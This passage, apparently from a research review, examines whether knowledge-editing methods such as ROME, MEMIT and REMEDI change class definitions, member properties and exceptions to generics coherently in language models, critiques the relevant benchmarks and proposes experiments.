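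The scores could also overstate how often a model applied the new definition. The test question contains the class name that ROME's edit targets, so the edit might make the model answer "no" only by disrupting the usual "yes". Asking about new members of the class would help rule this out. If "military person" now means someone who rides in horse races, a model that applies the definition should accept a jockey as a military person, but Instance Change covers only the old members.

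Taking the new definition from a distant class made little difference, which adds to this doubt. ROME's score in Llama-2 rose only from 32.74% to 34.51%, and MEMIT's from 30.75% to 35.62%. An army officer cannot be a "place of any size", so a model that checked the class's members against the new definition should have removed nearly all of them.

The low scores for putting the definition in the prompt are hard to interpret, because a sensible reader might take a sentence that defines soldiers as jockeys for a mistake and ignore it. ConceptEdit's prompt just states the new definition, followed by two worked examples and the question, whereas TAXI asked the model to imagine that a cobra was a dog. GPT-J's negative score has a different cause. Wang and colleagues tried to use only members that each model recognized, but when a model recognized none, they had it propose one itself. GPT-J sometimes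 rejected the members it had proposed when tested before the edit, then accepted them afterwards.

ConceptEdit also does not directly test generics. Most members of its classes are named people, organizations and places, not subclasses such as sparrows. Its edits change the definition of a class, but the benchmark does not test any particular property of the class's members. Some errors also come from DBpedia, which lists the Central African Republic Civil War as a military person.

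### When definitions accumulate

Wang and colleagues restored the original model after every edit. In *Perturbation-Restrained Sequential Model Editing*, Ma, Wang and colleagues (2024) used ROME to make 20 to 200 ConceptEdit edits to Llama-2 7B, one after another, and tested the model only at the end. They also tested their own correction, PRUNE, which shrinks the largest components of the accumulated weight change.

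| Edits | ROME: efficacy | ROME: Instance Change | With PRUNE: efficacy | With PRUNE: Instance Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 49.15 | 25 | 75.66 | 25 |
| 50 | 55.42 | 12 | 56.51 | 8 |
| 100 | 28.25 | 10 | 46.22 | 20 |
| 200 | 10.14 | −8.99 | 35.82 | 32 |

Ma and colleagues conclude that ROME mainly changes the definition, and that the model still assigns the old members to the class. The first row best supports this conclusion. With PRUNE, the model retained many more of the 20 new definitions, but Instance Change stayed at 25%. That 25% is probably only five members, so it is weak evidence.

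The later rows give little information about classes, because the edits had damaged the whole model. After 100 edits without PRUNE, Llama-2 scored zero on a test of whether one sentence follows from another. A model this damaged might affirm or deny that an officer is a military person for reasons unrelated to the definition.

Ma and colleagues also found that definitions were harder to retain than ordinary facts, and suggest this is because conceptual knowledge is more abstract. The target definitions in ConceptEdit average 13 tokens, and their length may matter just as much, as it does for free text.

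### Tracing a class and its members

Wang and colleagues also used causal tracing in Llama-2-7B-Chat, mainly on the class "publisher" and its members. They added noise to the member's name in prompts of the form "[member] is a type of", and to the class name in "The definition of [class] is".

For the members, the results resembled earlier ones for facts. For the definition, both attention and the MLP layers mattered at the early site. When the prompt contained both names, in the form "Whether [member] is a type of [class]", the strong attention effects moved to the first ten of the 32 layers. Wang and colleagues suggest that this difference could explain why editing methods change definitions more easily than membership.

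The traces may differ partly because the prompts do. The model must complete the first prompt with a class, the second with the start of a definition and the third with a verdict, and it may need different layers for these tasks even if it draws on the same knowledge. To compare the two names in the third prompt, it must also use attention to move information from one to the other. The traces are therefore compatible with either a shared representation of publishers or separate ones.

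### Adding a feature to a class

A model might know things about a class besides its definition, and perhaps uses some of them more. *Inspecting and Editing Knowledge Representations in Language Models* (Hernandez, Li and Andreas, 2023) tested whether adding one feature to a class also changes which related features the model attributes to it. If olives were made of metal, for example, they should also be more likely to be shiny and less likely to be edible.

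Their method, REMEDI, edits a hidden state while the model is running and leaves the weights unchanged. To add "is made of metal" to "olive", it works as follows:

1. It runs the model on text containing the feature and averages the hidden states of the feature's words. The result is the vector $h_{\text{attr}}$.
2. It transforms this vector with a matrix $W$ and a constant vector $b$, both of which it has learned from examples.
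3. It adds the result to the hidden state at "olive", $h_{\text{entity}}$, at one layer:

$$z = h_{\text{entity}} + W h_{\text{attr}} + b.$$

4. It lets the model continue from the new state, $z$.

The change lasts only for that mention of "olive", so REMEDI doesn't affect later text about other things, but it also can't change the model permanently.

For the test with features, Hernandez and colleagues used psychologists' feature norms, which cover 541 classes and 2,526 features. The norms record how many of about thirty people gave each feature for a class. The researchers edited GPT-J at layer 12 to add features to classes, then measured how the probability changed for features that often occur with the added one, features the class originally had, and random features.

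One example edit added "is used for chopping wood" to seven different classes. Related features had a high probability after the edit. The next table compares results over the whole test set for REMEDI and for putting the new feature in the prompt as a sentence. The changes are in percentage points, with standard deviations in brackets.

| Method | Related features | Original features | Random features |
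|---|---|---|---|
| Feature in the prompt | +0.4 (0.7) | 0.0 (1.7) | 0.0 (0.0) |
| REMEDI | +7.1 (5.2) | +0.5 (3.6) | +0.2 (0.9) |

REMEDI raised the probability of related features about 18 times as much as the prompt did, with little effect on random ones. It also brought the model's probabilities for related features closer to how often the features occur together in people's answers, raising the correlation from 0.11 to 0.29, compared with 0.16 for the prompt. The average probability of a class's original features barely changed, but the large standard deviation shows that some became more probable and others less. Their correlation with the human norms fell from 0.26 to 0.19, as one would expect if an olive made of metal has fewer of an olive's usual features.

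Hernandez and colleagues trained REMEDI for this test on 5,000 pairs of features that occur together in the same norms. For each pair, they added one feature to a class that had neither, and adjusted $W$ and $b$ to make the other feature more probable. REMEDI therefore learned to raise related features, so the result does not establish that GPT-J has a connected store of features and that REMEDI activates part of it. The test used different pairs, but the researchers divided the pairs at random, so a feature in a test pair could also appear in training, paired with a different feature.

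Some of the knowledge about which features belong together may therefore be in $W$ and $b$, not in GPT-J. The prompt had no such training, so the comparison is unequal. A stricter test would train REMEDI only to make the added feature itself more probable, or exclude every test-set feature from training. If adding "is made of metal" still made "is shiny" more probable, that would be stronger evidence that the connection comes from the language model.

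The weak result for the prompt is also dated. Hernandez and colleagues acknowledge that GPT-4 could handle most of their prompts without REMEDI. GPT-J often failed to use information in its prompt, so its failure to infer that metal olives are shiny may be due more to poor use of context than to how it organized its knowledge.

The experiment covers only effects within a single class. It tests whether changing one feature of olives affects their other features, but not whether it affects a particular variety of olive. REMEDI would not affect a sentence about Kalamatas unless someone also applied it to that word.

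### Edits at different levels of a hierarchy

More recently, Luo, Zhou and colleagues (*KnowledgeSmith*, 2025) compared edits to broad and narrow knowledge in larger models, testing 13 models with 1 to 123 billion parameters. They used GPT-4o to organize knowledge from biology, economics, history and physics into root, intermediate and leaf levels, then edited each level with AlphaEdit, using 1 to 10,000 training examples.

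Leaf edits could reach nearly perfect accuracy on questions from the edited domain, and they needed fewer examples. Maximum accuracy was lower for intermediate edits and lowest for root edits. Luo and colleagues say this is because a change at the root must apply consistently to everything below it. Smaller models changed quickly, but editing them often damaged other knowledge. Larger models needed more examples and preserved more of what they knew.

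The levels in KnowledgeSmith represent breadth of topic, not classes and their members, so this result doesn't show that edits to classes are harder than edits to members. For general relativity, a root question is about what the theory is, and a leaf question is about how it predicted the bending of light. The bending of light is a consequence of the theory, not a kind of general relativity, so it doesn't inherit properties from the theory as a sparrow inherits flight from birds. Root knowledge may also be harder to change in models simply because it appears more often in their training data.

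The paper gives conflicting accounts of how far the edits spread. According to its introduction, edits alter related knowledge too much, especially at higher levels, but according to its results section, the problem occurs especially at lower levels. Edits often spread too far in both accounts, but it is unclear whether a change to something general spreads further than a change to something specific.

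As the number of training examples grew, accuracy on questions in the edited direction levelled off or fell, while answers to reversed questions remained stable. Luo and colleagues interpret this as a sign that the models kept contradictory knowledge. For example, after an edit to "Paris is the capital of France", a model may give the same answer as before when the question starts from France. Similarly, in TAXI, a model edited to classify a cobra as a dog still lists the same kinds of dog.

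### One store for the class or a copy for each member

If Llama-2 stored the properties of dogs only once and looked them up through the class, then after an edit turned a cobra into a dog, the model should answer questions about the cobra as well as it does about other animals. Consistency should then be about 78%, the unedited model's accuracy on the unchanged properties. If the model instead stored every property separately for each member of a class, changing the cobra's category should not affect its properties, and consistency should stay near 14%. The estimate for ROME's successful edits is 51%, well away from both figures.

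This may be because the hidden state at "cobra" contains both general information, which later layers use for many animals, and associations specific to cobras. An edit that makes the state more doglike would change the answers that depend on the general information, while the specific associations would still make "hiss" more likely. Rare members should have fewer such associations, which fits ROME's small advantage on rare members. But if word association accounts for much of ROME's score, less of the 51% comes from anything like consulting a class.

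Most members stayed in their class when its definition changed. This is weaker evidence for separate storage than it seems, because a model could have one shared store of knowledge about publishers and a memorized definition of the word, stored apart from it. Editing the definition would then leave the members unchanged even though the model did not store its knowledge member by member. People similarly learn what dogs are largely from meeting dogs and hearing about them, and can recognize a dog without recalling a dictionary definition.

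The results also depend too much on the editing method for any single score to settle the question. In the same Llama-2 model, finetuning changed a cobra's category but hardly any of its properties above chance, while ROME changed many of them. In ConceptEdit, finetuning moved almost no members in Llama-2, but in GPT-J it moved more than ROME did. How a model stored its knowledge before an edit cannot depend on the method later used to edit it, so these scores describe how each edit interacts with the model's knowledge and give only indirect evidence of how that knowledge was organized.

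The most direct test of the question, which none of these experiments includes, would be to edit a property of the class, for example from "dogs bark" to "dogs meow", and then ask the model what sound Labradors and Pekingese make, without using the word "dog". If all the breeds changed together, the model would probably be using something they share. If none changed, it could mean either that the model stores the sound separately for each breed or that the edit changed only its response to the word "dogs". Repeating the edit with a method that does not write at a chosen word would help distinguish these explanations.

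## Typical members, exceptions and how properties are passed down

If a model represents a property as shared by birds, editing that property for birds in general should change the model's answers about particular kinds of bird. But generics have exceptions, so an edit that changes the answers for every kind can be as wrong as one that changes none. Evaluating the edit therefore requires a standard for which answers should change.

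### What a correct edit of a generic should do

Suppose a model wrongly rejects "birds can fly" and an edit corrects it. The edited model should then give these verdicts:

| Statement | Verdict | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Birds can fly | True | This is the request |
| Sparrows can fly | True | Typical members acquire the property by default |
| Penguins can fly | False | Known exceptions keep their status |
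| All birds can fly | False | A generic does not imply an "all" statement |
| Zebras can fly | False | Zebras are not birds |
| Penguins have feathers | True | An exception to one property keeps the others |

For statements about particular kinds, the rule takes the same form as the general definition of a good edit. Let $C$ be the class, $P$ the property, $E_P$ the set of members known to lack $P$, and $v$ the model's verdict. Then

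$$v_{\text{edited}}(x \text{ has } P) = \begin{cases} \text{True} & \text{if } x \in C \text{ and } x \notin E_P \\ v_{\text{original}}(x \text{ has } P) & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

The exceptions depend on the property. Penguins are an exception to the rule that birds fly, but an edit adding that birds have a newly discovered hormone should apply to penguins too.

It is debatable how confidently an edited model should extend a new fact about birds, such as their having a certain hormone, to penguins. *From Statistical Knowledge Bases to Degrees of Belief*, a work on default reasoning, calls it undesirable for one exceptional trait to block the inheritance of every other property, so penguins should still be warm-blooded. It also gives the opposing argument that caution about all of penguins' properties is reasonable because they are known to be unusual birds. A test could allow an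 edited model to have lower confidence about the hormone in penguins than in sparrows, but not to change its answers about feathers.

The usual tests of generalization and specificity leave out exceptions. *Towards Reliable, Generalizable, and Specific In-Context Knowledge Editing via Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends generalization to questions whose answers logically depend on the edited fact, but this broader definition leaves out exceptions too. Whether penguins can fly is clearly related to whether birds can, but neither answer follows logically from the other, and strictly speaking the same is true of sparrows.

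### Passing a new property from a class to its members

A made-up property gives the clearest test of whether a model passes properties down, because the model can't have learned from its training text which birds have it. In *Characterizing the Role of Similarity in the Property Inferences of Language Models*, Rodriguez, Mueller and Misra (2024) told models that birds are "daxable" and asked whether robins are daxable too. They tested four instruction-tuned models with 2 to 9 billion parameters.

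The question behind the experiment comes from psychology. Sloman found in 1998 that people extend a new property from birds to robins more readily than from birds to penguins, although they agree that both are birds. He concluded that people might just judge how similar two things are, without consulting a stored hierarchy of classes.

To separate the two explanations, Rodriguez and colleagues took 2,016 pairs of a class and a member from a database of everyday objects. They added an equal number of pairs in which the second thing was not a member, half of them very similar to the class and half very dissimilar. They chose these non-members twice, once using a similarity measure based on word senses and once using one based on human judgements, in which people had picked the odd one out of three things such as a crow, a sparrow and a ship. On the human-derived measure, similarity to birds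 is 0.95 for eagles, 0.92 for bees and 0.82 for penguins, so a model that relied on similarity alone would extend a bird's properties more readily to bees than to penguins.

The models gave the right answer for 79% to 85% of pairs with the human-derived measure and 84% to 90% with the other. Guessing would give 50%. When the question asked about a different made-up property from the one in the premise, the models correctly preferred "No" in 83% to 98% of cases, so they were not just answering "Yes" whenever two things belonged together.

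Similarity mattered as well. The correlation between a model's preference for "Yes" and the human-derived similarity was 0.59 to 0.68, compared with 0.26 to 0.42 for word senses. These figures probably overstate the separate effect of similarity, because they appear to cover members and non-members together. Rodriguez and colleagues placed each class at the average position of its members, which tends to make members similar to their class, so a model that used only membership would also produce a positive correlation. The averages within each group are better evidence. The models preferred "Yes" more strongly for members that were more similar to their class. Similarity also raised the preference for "Yes" among non-members, but rarely past the halfway point, and only Llama 3 8B, on average, extended the property to similar non-members.

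Rodriguez and colleagues suggest that membership may determine whether a thing inherits a property, and that similarity may determine how strongly it does. This matters for experiments such as TAXI, which assume that a cobra reclassified as a dog should acquire a dog's properties as fully as a Labrador would. If models attribute a category's properties less strongly to unusual members even before any edit, the cobra may fall short after an edit partly because it is an unusual dog.

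The models were much less reliable about direction. When Rodriguez and colleagues swapped the nouns in the member pairs, so that the premise was about robins and the question about birds, Gemma 2 9B changed its answer from "Yes" to "No" in 49% of cases, and the other three models did so in 24% to 38%. Birds may share a robin's property, but that inference is weaker than the one from birds to robins. For an edit, the risk is that a change to one member spreads to the whole class. The wording of the prompt also had a large effect. Another prompt raised the figure for Gemma 2 2B from 24% to 55%.

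### Membership and similarity inside the model

Rodriguez and colleagues then looked for the part of a hidden state that represents membership. Causal tracing restores a whole state and can't separate the different kinds of information in it. Distributed alignment search (DAS) looks for a smaller part, a set of directions within the state that corresponds to one step in a proposed chain of reasoning. Here the step is "B is a kind of A". The search works as follows:

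1. The researchers choose a base question with the answer "No", such as whether orchids are daxable given that birds are, and a source question with the answer "Yes", such as the same one about robins.
2. They run the model on both and record the hidden states at the same layer and token, $h_{\text{base}}$ and $h_{\text{source}}$.
3. They rotate both states with a matrix $R$, replace some of the base state's rotated coordinates with those of the source, and rotate the result back.
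4. They let the base run continue from the new state. If the replaced coordinates carry the membership judgement, the answer should change from "No" to "Yes".

In symbols, the new state is

$$h_{\text{new}} = R^\top\big((1-m)\odot R\,h_{\text{base}} + m \odot R\,h_{\text{source}}\big),$$

where $m$ is 1 for the coordinates to be replaced and 0 for the others, and $\odot$ multiplies the vectors number by number. Training adjusts the rotation and the number of coordinates until the swaps produce the predicted answers as often as possible. The score, interchange intervention accuracy, is the share of new question pairs for which they do.

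The swaps worked best at the last token of the second noun ("robins"), around layer 10 in Mistral 7B and layers 10 to 20 in Gemma 2 9B, and at the end of the prompt. They worked poorly at the first noun ("birds"), as one would expect, because the model computes its state there before it processes the second noun.

Rodriguez and colleagues retested the directions on hard pairs (only dissimilar members and similar non-members) to see whether they encoded membership or similarity. The table gives percentages for the pairs based on human-derived similarity, at the best location in each model.

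| Model | Correct answers without a swap | Successful swaps, mixed pairs | Successful swaps, hard pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 79 | 80 | 63 |
| Mistral 7B | 80 | 83 | 65 |
| Llama 3 8B | 79 | 80 | 63 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 85 | 85 | 67 |

The drop of 17 to 18 points suggests that the directions encode similarity as well as membership, even though the training pairs were balanced so that similarity alone could not give the right answer. The drop was only 3 to 5 points with word-sense similarity. When the researchers trained the search on similar members and dissimilar non-members, so that either similarity or membership was enough to tell them apart, performance on the hard pairs also fell substantially. They conclude that similarity and membership are fundamentally entangled in these models.

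Part of the drop may come from failed swaps that just reproduce the models' ordinary errors. The first two columns of figures show that swaps on mixed pairs succeed about as often as the model answers correctly by itself, and the models already do worse on unusual members and similar non-members. If a model wrongly answers that penguins are not daxable, copying its state for penguins into another question will also give the wrong answer, even if the search has found the right directions. Repeating the test on hard pairs that the model already answers correctly would show how much of the drop remains.

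The search might also create a mechanism rather than find one that the model already uses. As a control, Rodriguez and colleagues replaced "Yes" and "No" with two irrelevant words, "chart" and "view", and the scores were always lower. This shows that the search can't simply attach any output to any state, but it doesn't rule out the problem that Makelov and colleagues found in MLP activations, where a learned direction opened a path that the model did not normally use.

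In the larger Gemma model, the directions seem to represent more than a vague association. Among swaps that had changed "No" to "Yes", only 7% to 8% still worked at the second noun when the nouns were in reverse order, so the directions there distinguish "robins are birds" from "birds are robins". In Gemma 2 2B, 71% to 77% still worked.

These experiments supplied the new property in the prompt instead of editing it into the models, so the models only had to apply it. An edited model also has to recall the property from its changed weights. Rodriguez and colleagues propose measuring how knowledge editing affects the directions they found, which would test whether models use the same membership judgement when applying an edited property.

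### How far an edit to "birds" reaches

For MEMIT, part of the answer follows from $s$, the share of an edit's change that reaches another key. If $C_0 = \lambda I$, so that the method protects all directions equally, and both keys have length one, this share is their cosine similarity:

$$s = \frac{k^\top C_0^{-1} k'}{k^\top C_0^{-1} k} = k^\top k' = \cos(k, k').$$

Suppose, for illustration, that the cosine between "birds" and "sparrows" is 0.5 and the cosine between "birds" and "penguins" is 0.4. An edit at "birds" then gives sparrows 50% of the change and penguins 40%. If a statement needs 45% of the change to become True, the model will correctly label "sparrows fly" True and "penguins fly" False. If the threshold is 30%, both statements will become True, and if it is 60%, neither will. The 45% threshold gives the correct result only because of the values chosen. If hummingbirds had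 a cosine of 0.35 with "birds", no threshold could include them and exclude penguins.

The edit spreads according to how similar the keys are, not according to category membership. *Generalizable Model Editing Could Be More Than Direct Generalization* attributes an edit's wider effects to built-in tendencies, and this is an explicit example of one.

Sparing penguins takes a separate constraint. One way is to add the key for "penguins" to the same update with a residual of zero, which asks the layer to leave its output there unchanged. With $c$ for the cosine between "birds" and "penguins", the share that penguins receive becomes

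$$s_{\text{penguins}} = \frac{\lambda c}{1 + \lambda - c^2}.$$

The effect on sparrows depends on how similar they are to penguins. The next table assumes a cosine similarity of 0.6, which is also an invented number.

| Word | Edit to "birds" alone | Penguins protected, $\lambda = 1$ | Penguins protected, $\lambda = 0.1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Birds | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Sparrows | 50% | 41% | 33% |
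| Penguins | 40% | 22% | 4% |

A smaller $\lambda$ enforces the constraint more strictly but weakens the protection of everything else the layer does. In this example, a stricter exception for penguins also weakens the generalization for typical members such as sparrows, because the keys for penguins and sparrows overlap.

A real $C_0$ could change these numbers greatly, because it discounts overlap in directions that ordinary text uses often. Suppose half of the squared length of the "birds" key lies in a common direction and half in a rare one, and $C_0$ penalizes changes in the common direction four times as strongly. If the cosine of 0.5 for sparrows comes entirely from the common direction and the 0.4 for penguins entirely from the rare one, sparrows receive 20% of the change and penguins 64%. Shares can also be negative, which would push a verdict the wrong way. Yan and colleagues'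 measurements imply low shares even for rephrased names, so an edit to "birds" might reach few kinds of bird. The shares don't translate directly into verdicts, because later layers process the change and MEMIT spreads its edits over several layers. Nobody appears to have measured these shares for a class and its members.

Some exceptions would be harder to protect than penguins. Allaway and colleagues (2024) also generated exceptions that depend on circumstances, such as birds with a broken wing. In "birds with a broken wing can fly", the word "birds" comes first, so its key is the same as in "birds can fly". This is another case of the slot effect, and the exception receives the whole change. The model can reach the right verdict only through later processing, after it has read about the wing.

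"All birds can fly" has nearly the same problem. The word "all" comes before "birds" and can alter its key, but perhaps not by much in an early layer. An edit that makes the model judge "birds can fly" as True may therefore shift its judgment of "all birds can fly" towards True almost as much.

### Whether models confuse "birds" with "all birds"

An edited model may mishandle statements with "all" because the original model already did. People have the same difficulty. Allaway and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which adults accepted "all ducks lay eggs" in about half of trials, and in almost 20% even when they had just judged that male ducks do not lay eggs.

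Ralethe and Buys (2022), in *Generic Overgeneralization in Pre-trained Language Models*, looked for this tendency in BERT and RoBERTa, two older models that fill in missing words. Given a blank before "lions have manes", BERT ranked "all" first and RoBERTa ranked it third, although only adult males normally have manes. Ralethe and Buys then trained both models further on about 400,000 triples about animals and descriptions from a website. The models became much less likely to fill the blank with a quantity word, and their top choices for lions became words such as "mountain" and "male".

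This evidence is weaker than it looks, because Ralethe and Buys counted "some", "few" and "many" as signs of overgeneralization along with "all". Allaway and colleagues object that "some ducks lay eggs" is true. They counted only "all" and "every" and still found overgeneralization in GPT-3, GPT-3.5-Turbo, GPT-4 and Llama-2 7B. Mentioning an exception did not entirely remove it.

Ralethe and Buys also tested whether the added knowledge helped the models reject wrongly quantified statements, such as "most lions have manes" and "few tigers have stripes". The models rejected 6–10% of these statements before the added training and 12–19% after it. The classifier had learned to separate generics from statements about individuals, such as "the snake laid some eggs", but not true statements from false ones. It may have accepted "most lions have manes" because the sentence is about lions in general.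 But even after the added training, both models ranked "manes" among the three most likely endings for "most lions have".

The study suggests a test for targeted edits, although it used continued training on a large collection of facts instead. After an edit to "birds can fly", a model should accept "some birds can fly" and reject "all birds can fly". Researchers should also test both statements before the edit, since the unedited model may already get the second one wrong. The edit has done harm if it makes the model more likely to accept "all birds can fly".

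### Whether an exception shakes the generic

Someone who takes "birds fly" to mean "all birds fly" should stop believing it on learning that penguins don't. In *Are LLMs classical or nonmonotonic reasoners?*, Leidinger, van Rooij and Shutova (2024) tested how seven open models, including Llama-2 13B and Mistral 7B, respond to such exceptions. After the models agreed with a generic, the researchers stated an exception, such as "penguins don't fly", and asked about the generic again.

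Agreement fell significantly in every model. For abstract generics of the form "birds have property P", it fell to zero in four of them. The paper's abstract nevertheless describes the models' behaviour as in accordance with human reasoning. That description fits poorly with the paper's premise that people keep believing a generic when they hear of an exception.

The models' agreement also fell after a supporting example, such as "owls fly", and after an irrelevant one about hoes. With irrelevant examples, four models dropped below 50% even on everyday generics. So the exceptions may not be the main cause of the drop. Repeating a question can suggest that the first answer was wrong, and a control that repeated the question with nothing in between would measure this effect. OpenHermes, a version of Mistral 7B, showed the clearest reaction to the exceptions themselves. For some abstract generics,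 it kept its answer after supporting and irrelevant examples and changed it only after exceptions.

Changing an answer about "property P" may also be reasonable. Nobody has background knowledge about the property, so learning that eagles lack it is a reason to doubt that birds have it. People already know that penguins can't fly, so being reminded of this gives them no new reason to doubt that birds fly.

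A model edited to accept "birds can fly" should still accept it after these additions, whether they mention penguins, owls or hoes. If acceptance drops more than it does for generics the same model learned in pretraining, that would suggest the edit is fragile, even if its efficacy score was perfect.

### Reasoning from a generic to a particular case

A model can accept "birds fly" and still apply it badly. *Generics and Default Reasoning in Large Language Models* tested 28 models, all from 2024 or earlier, on patterns of inference in which a conclusion is reasonable but not certain. Two of these patterns involve exceptions. In the Penguin Principle, birds fly, penguins don't, and Tweety is both a penguin and a bird. The model should conclude that Tweety doesn't fly, because the narrower class takes priority. In Independence, dogs are hairy and have four legs, and Fido is a three-legged dog.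 The model should still conclude that Fido is hairy.

On 15 uncontroversial patterns, including these two, the best models, Claude 3 Opus and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, were right about 96% of the time when they answered directly, where guessing would give 50%. Asking for written reasoning first lowered accuracy by an average of 11 points among the models that had scored above 75%. In some wrong answers, the models treated the generic as an "all" statement in their reasoning, and an exception as a counterexample.

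Further questions tested this confusion directly. From "cats are cute" and "Chuck is a cat", one may reasonably infer that Chuck is cute, but this does not follow deductively, as it would if all cats were cute. On average, the 28 models answered that the conclusion followed deductively in 75% of cases with the generic and 75% with "all".

A general preference for "yes" could explain some of this but not all of it, because when the premises stated that the individual lacked the property, the models correctly declined to infer it in 87% of cases. But those questions are easy, since the premises contain the answer.

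An edited model should handle both patterns with the new property. After an edit to "birds can fly", it should still conclude that a penguin named Tweety can't fly but has feathers. Researchers should ask for a direct answer and for written reasoning, since the reasoning might reveal that the model takes the sentence to mean "all birds can fly" even when the direct answer doesn't.

In *Evaluating Defeasible Reasoning in LLMs with DEFREASING*, Allaway and McKeown (2025) tested how 12 models adjust a conclusion about an invented kind of animal when given additional information. For example, if cats sleep in trees and a wumox is a cat, then wumoxes probably sleep in trees. Learning that leopards do too should strengthen the conclusion, learning that cheetahs don't should weaken it, and learning that cats also sleep in beds should have no effect. The best models reached an overall F1 score of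 only about 0.64. They generally recognized supporting evidence better than exceptions, and often relied on what they knew about real animals.

Invented kinds would be especially useful for testing an edited model, because there is no particular reason for the key for "wumox" to resemble the key for "birds". If a prompt says only that a wumox is a sparrow, and the edited model concludes that wumoxes can fly, it must have relied on the membership stated in the prompt. Replacing "sparrow" with "penguin" should reverse the answer.

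### The missing experiment

A brief search of work published up to October 2026 found no study that edits a generic and then tests its exceptions, though one may exist. Researchers have so far mostly studied edits and exceptions separately.

The 2024 collection by Allaway and colleagues provides the materials, with about 370,000 examples for some 17,000 generics. Only 44,724 are exceptions in the ordinary sense, such as ostriches, which are birds that can't fly. Many of the others are counterexamples to a different claim. For example, "Bats can fly" counts against "BIRDS can fly" when the stress implies that other animals can't. The examples would also need checking, because in a hand-labelled sample, about 11% of those that the automatic filter accepted as true were false.

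An experiment could use Rodriguez and colleagues' made-up properties. Researchers would write "birds are daxable" into a model's weights and ask whether sparrows, penguins and bees are daxable. They would then write both "birds are daxable" and "penguins are not daxable" into a fresh copy of the model, to test whether the exception holds, whether it extends to emperor penguins, and whether it makes the model less likely to call sparrows daxable. Giving an unedited model the same sentences in its prompt would show how much of any failure comes from the edit and how much from the model's reasoning.

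Tests with real properties would show whether a model uses exceptions it has already learned. The choice of birds matters because penguins are both flightless and unusual, so an edit could fail to spread to them merely because they are unusual. An edit that spreads by similarity would probably get the kakapo wrong, since it is a flightless parrot, and perhaps also hummingbirds, which are unusual but can fly.
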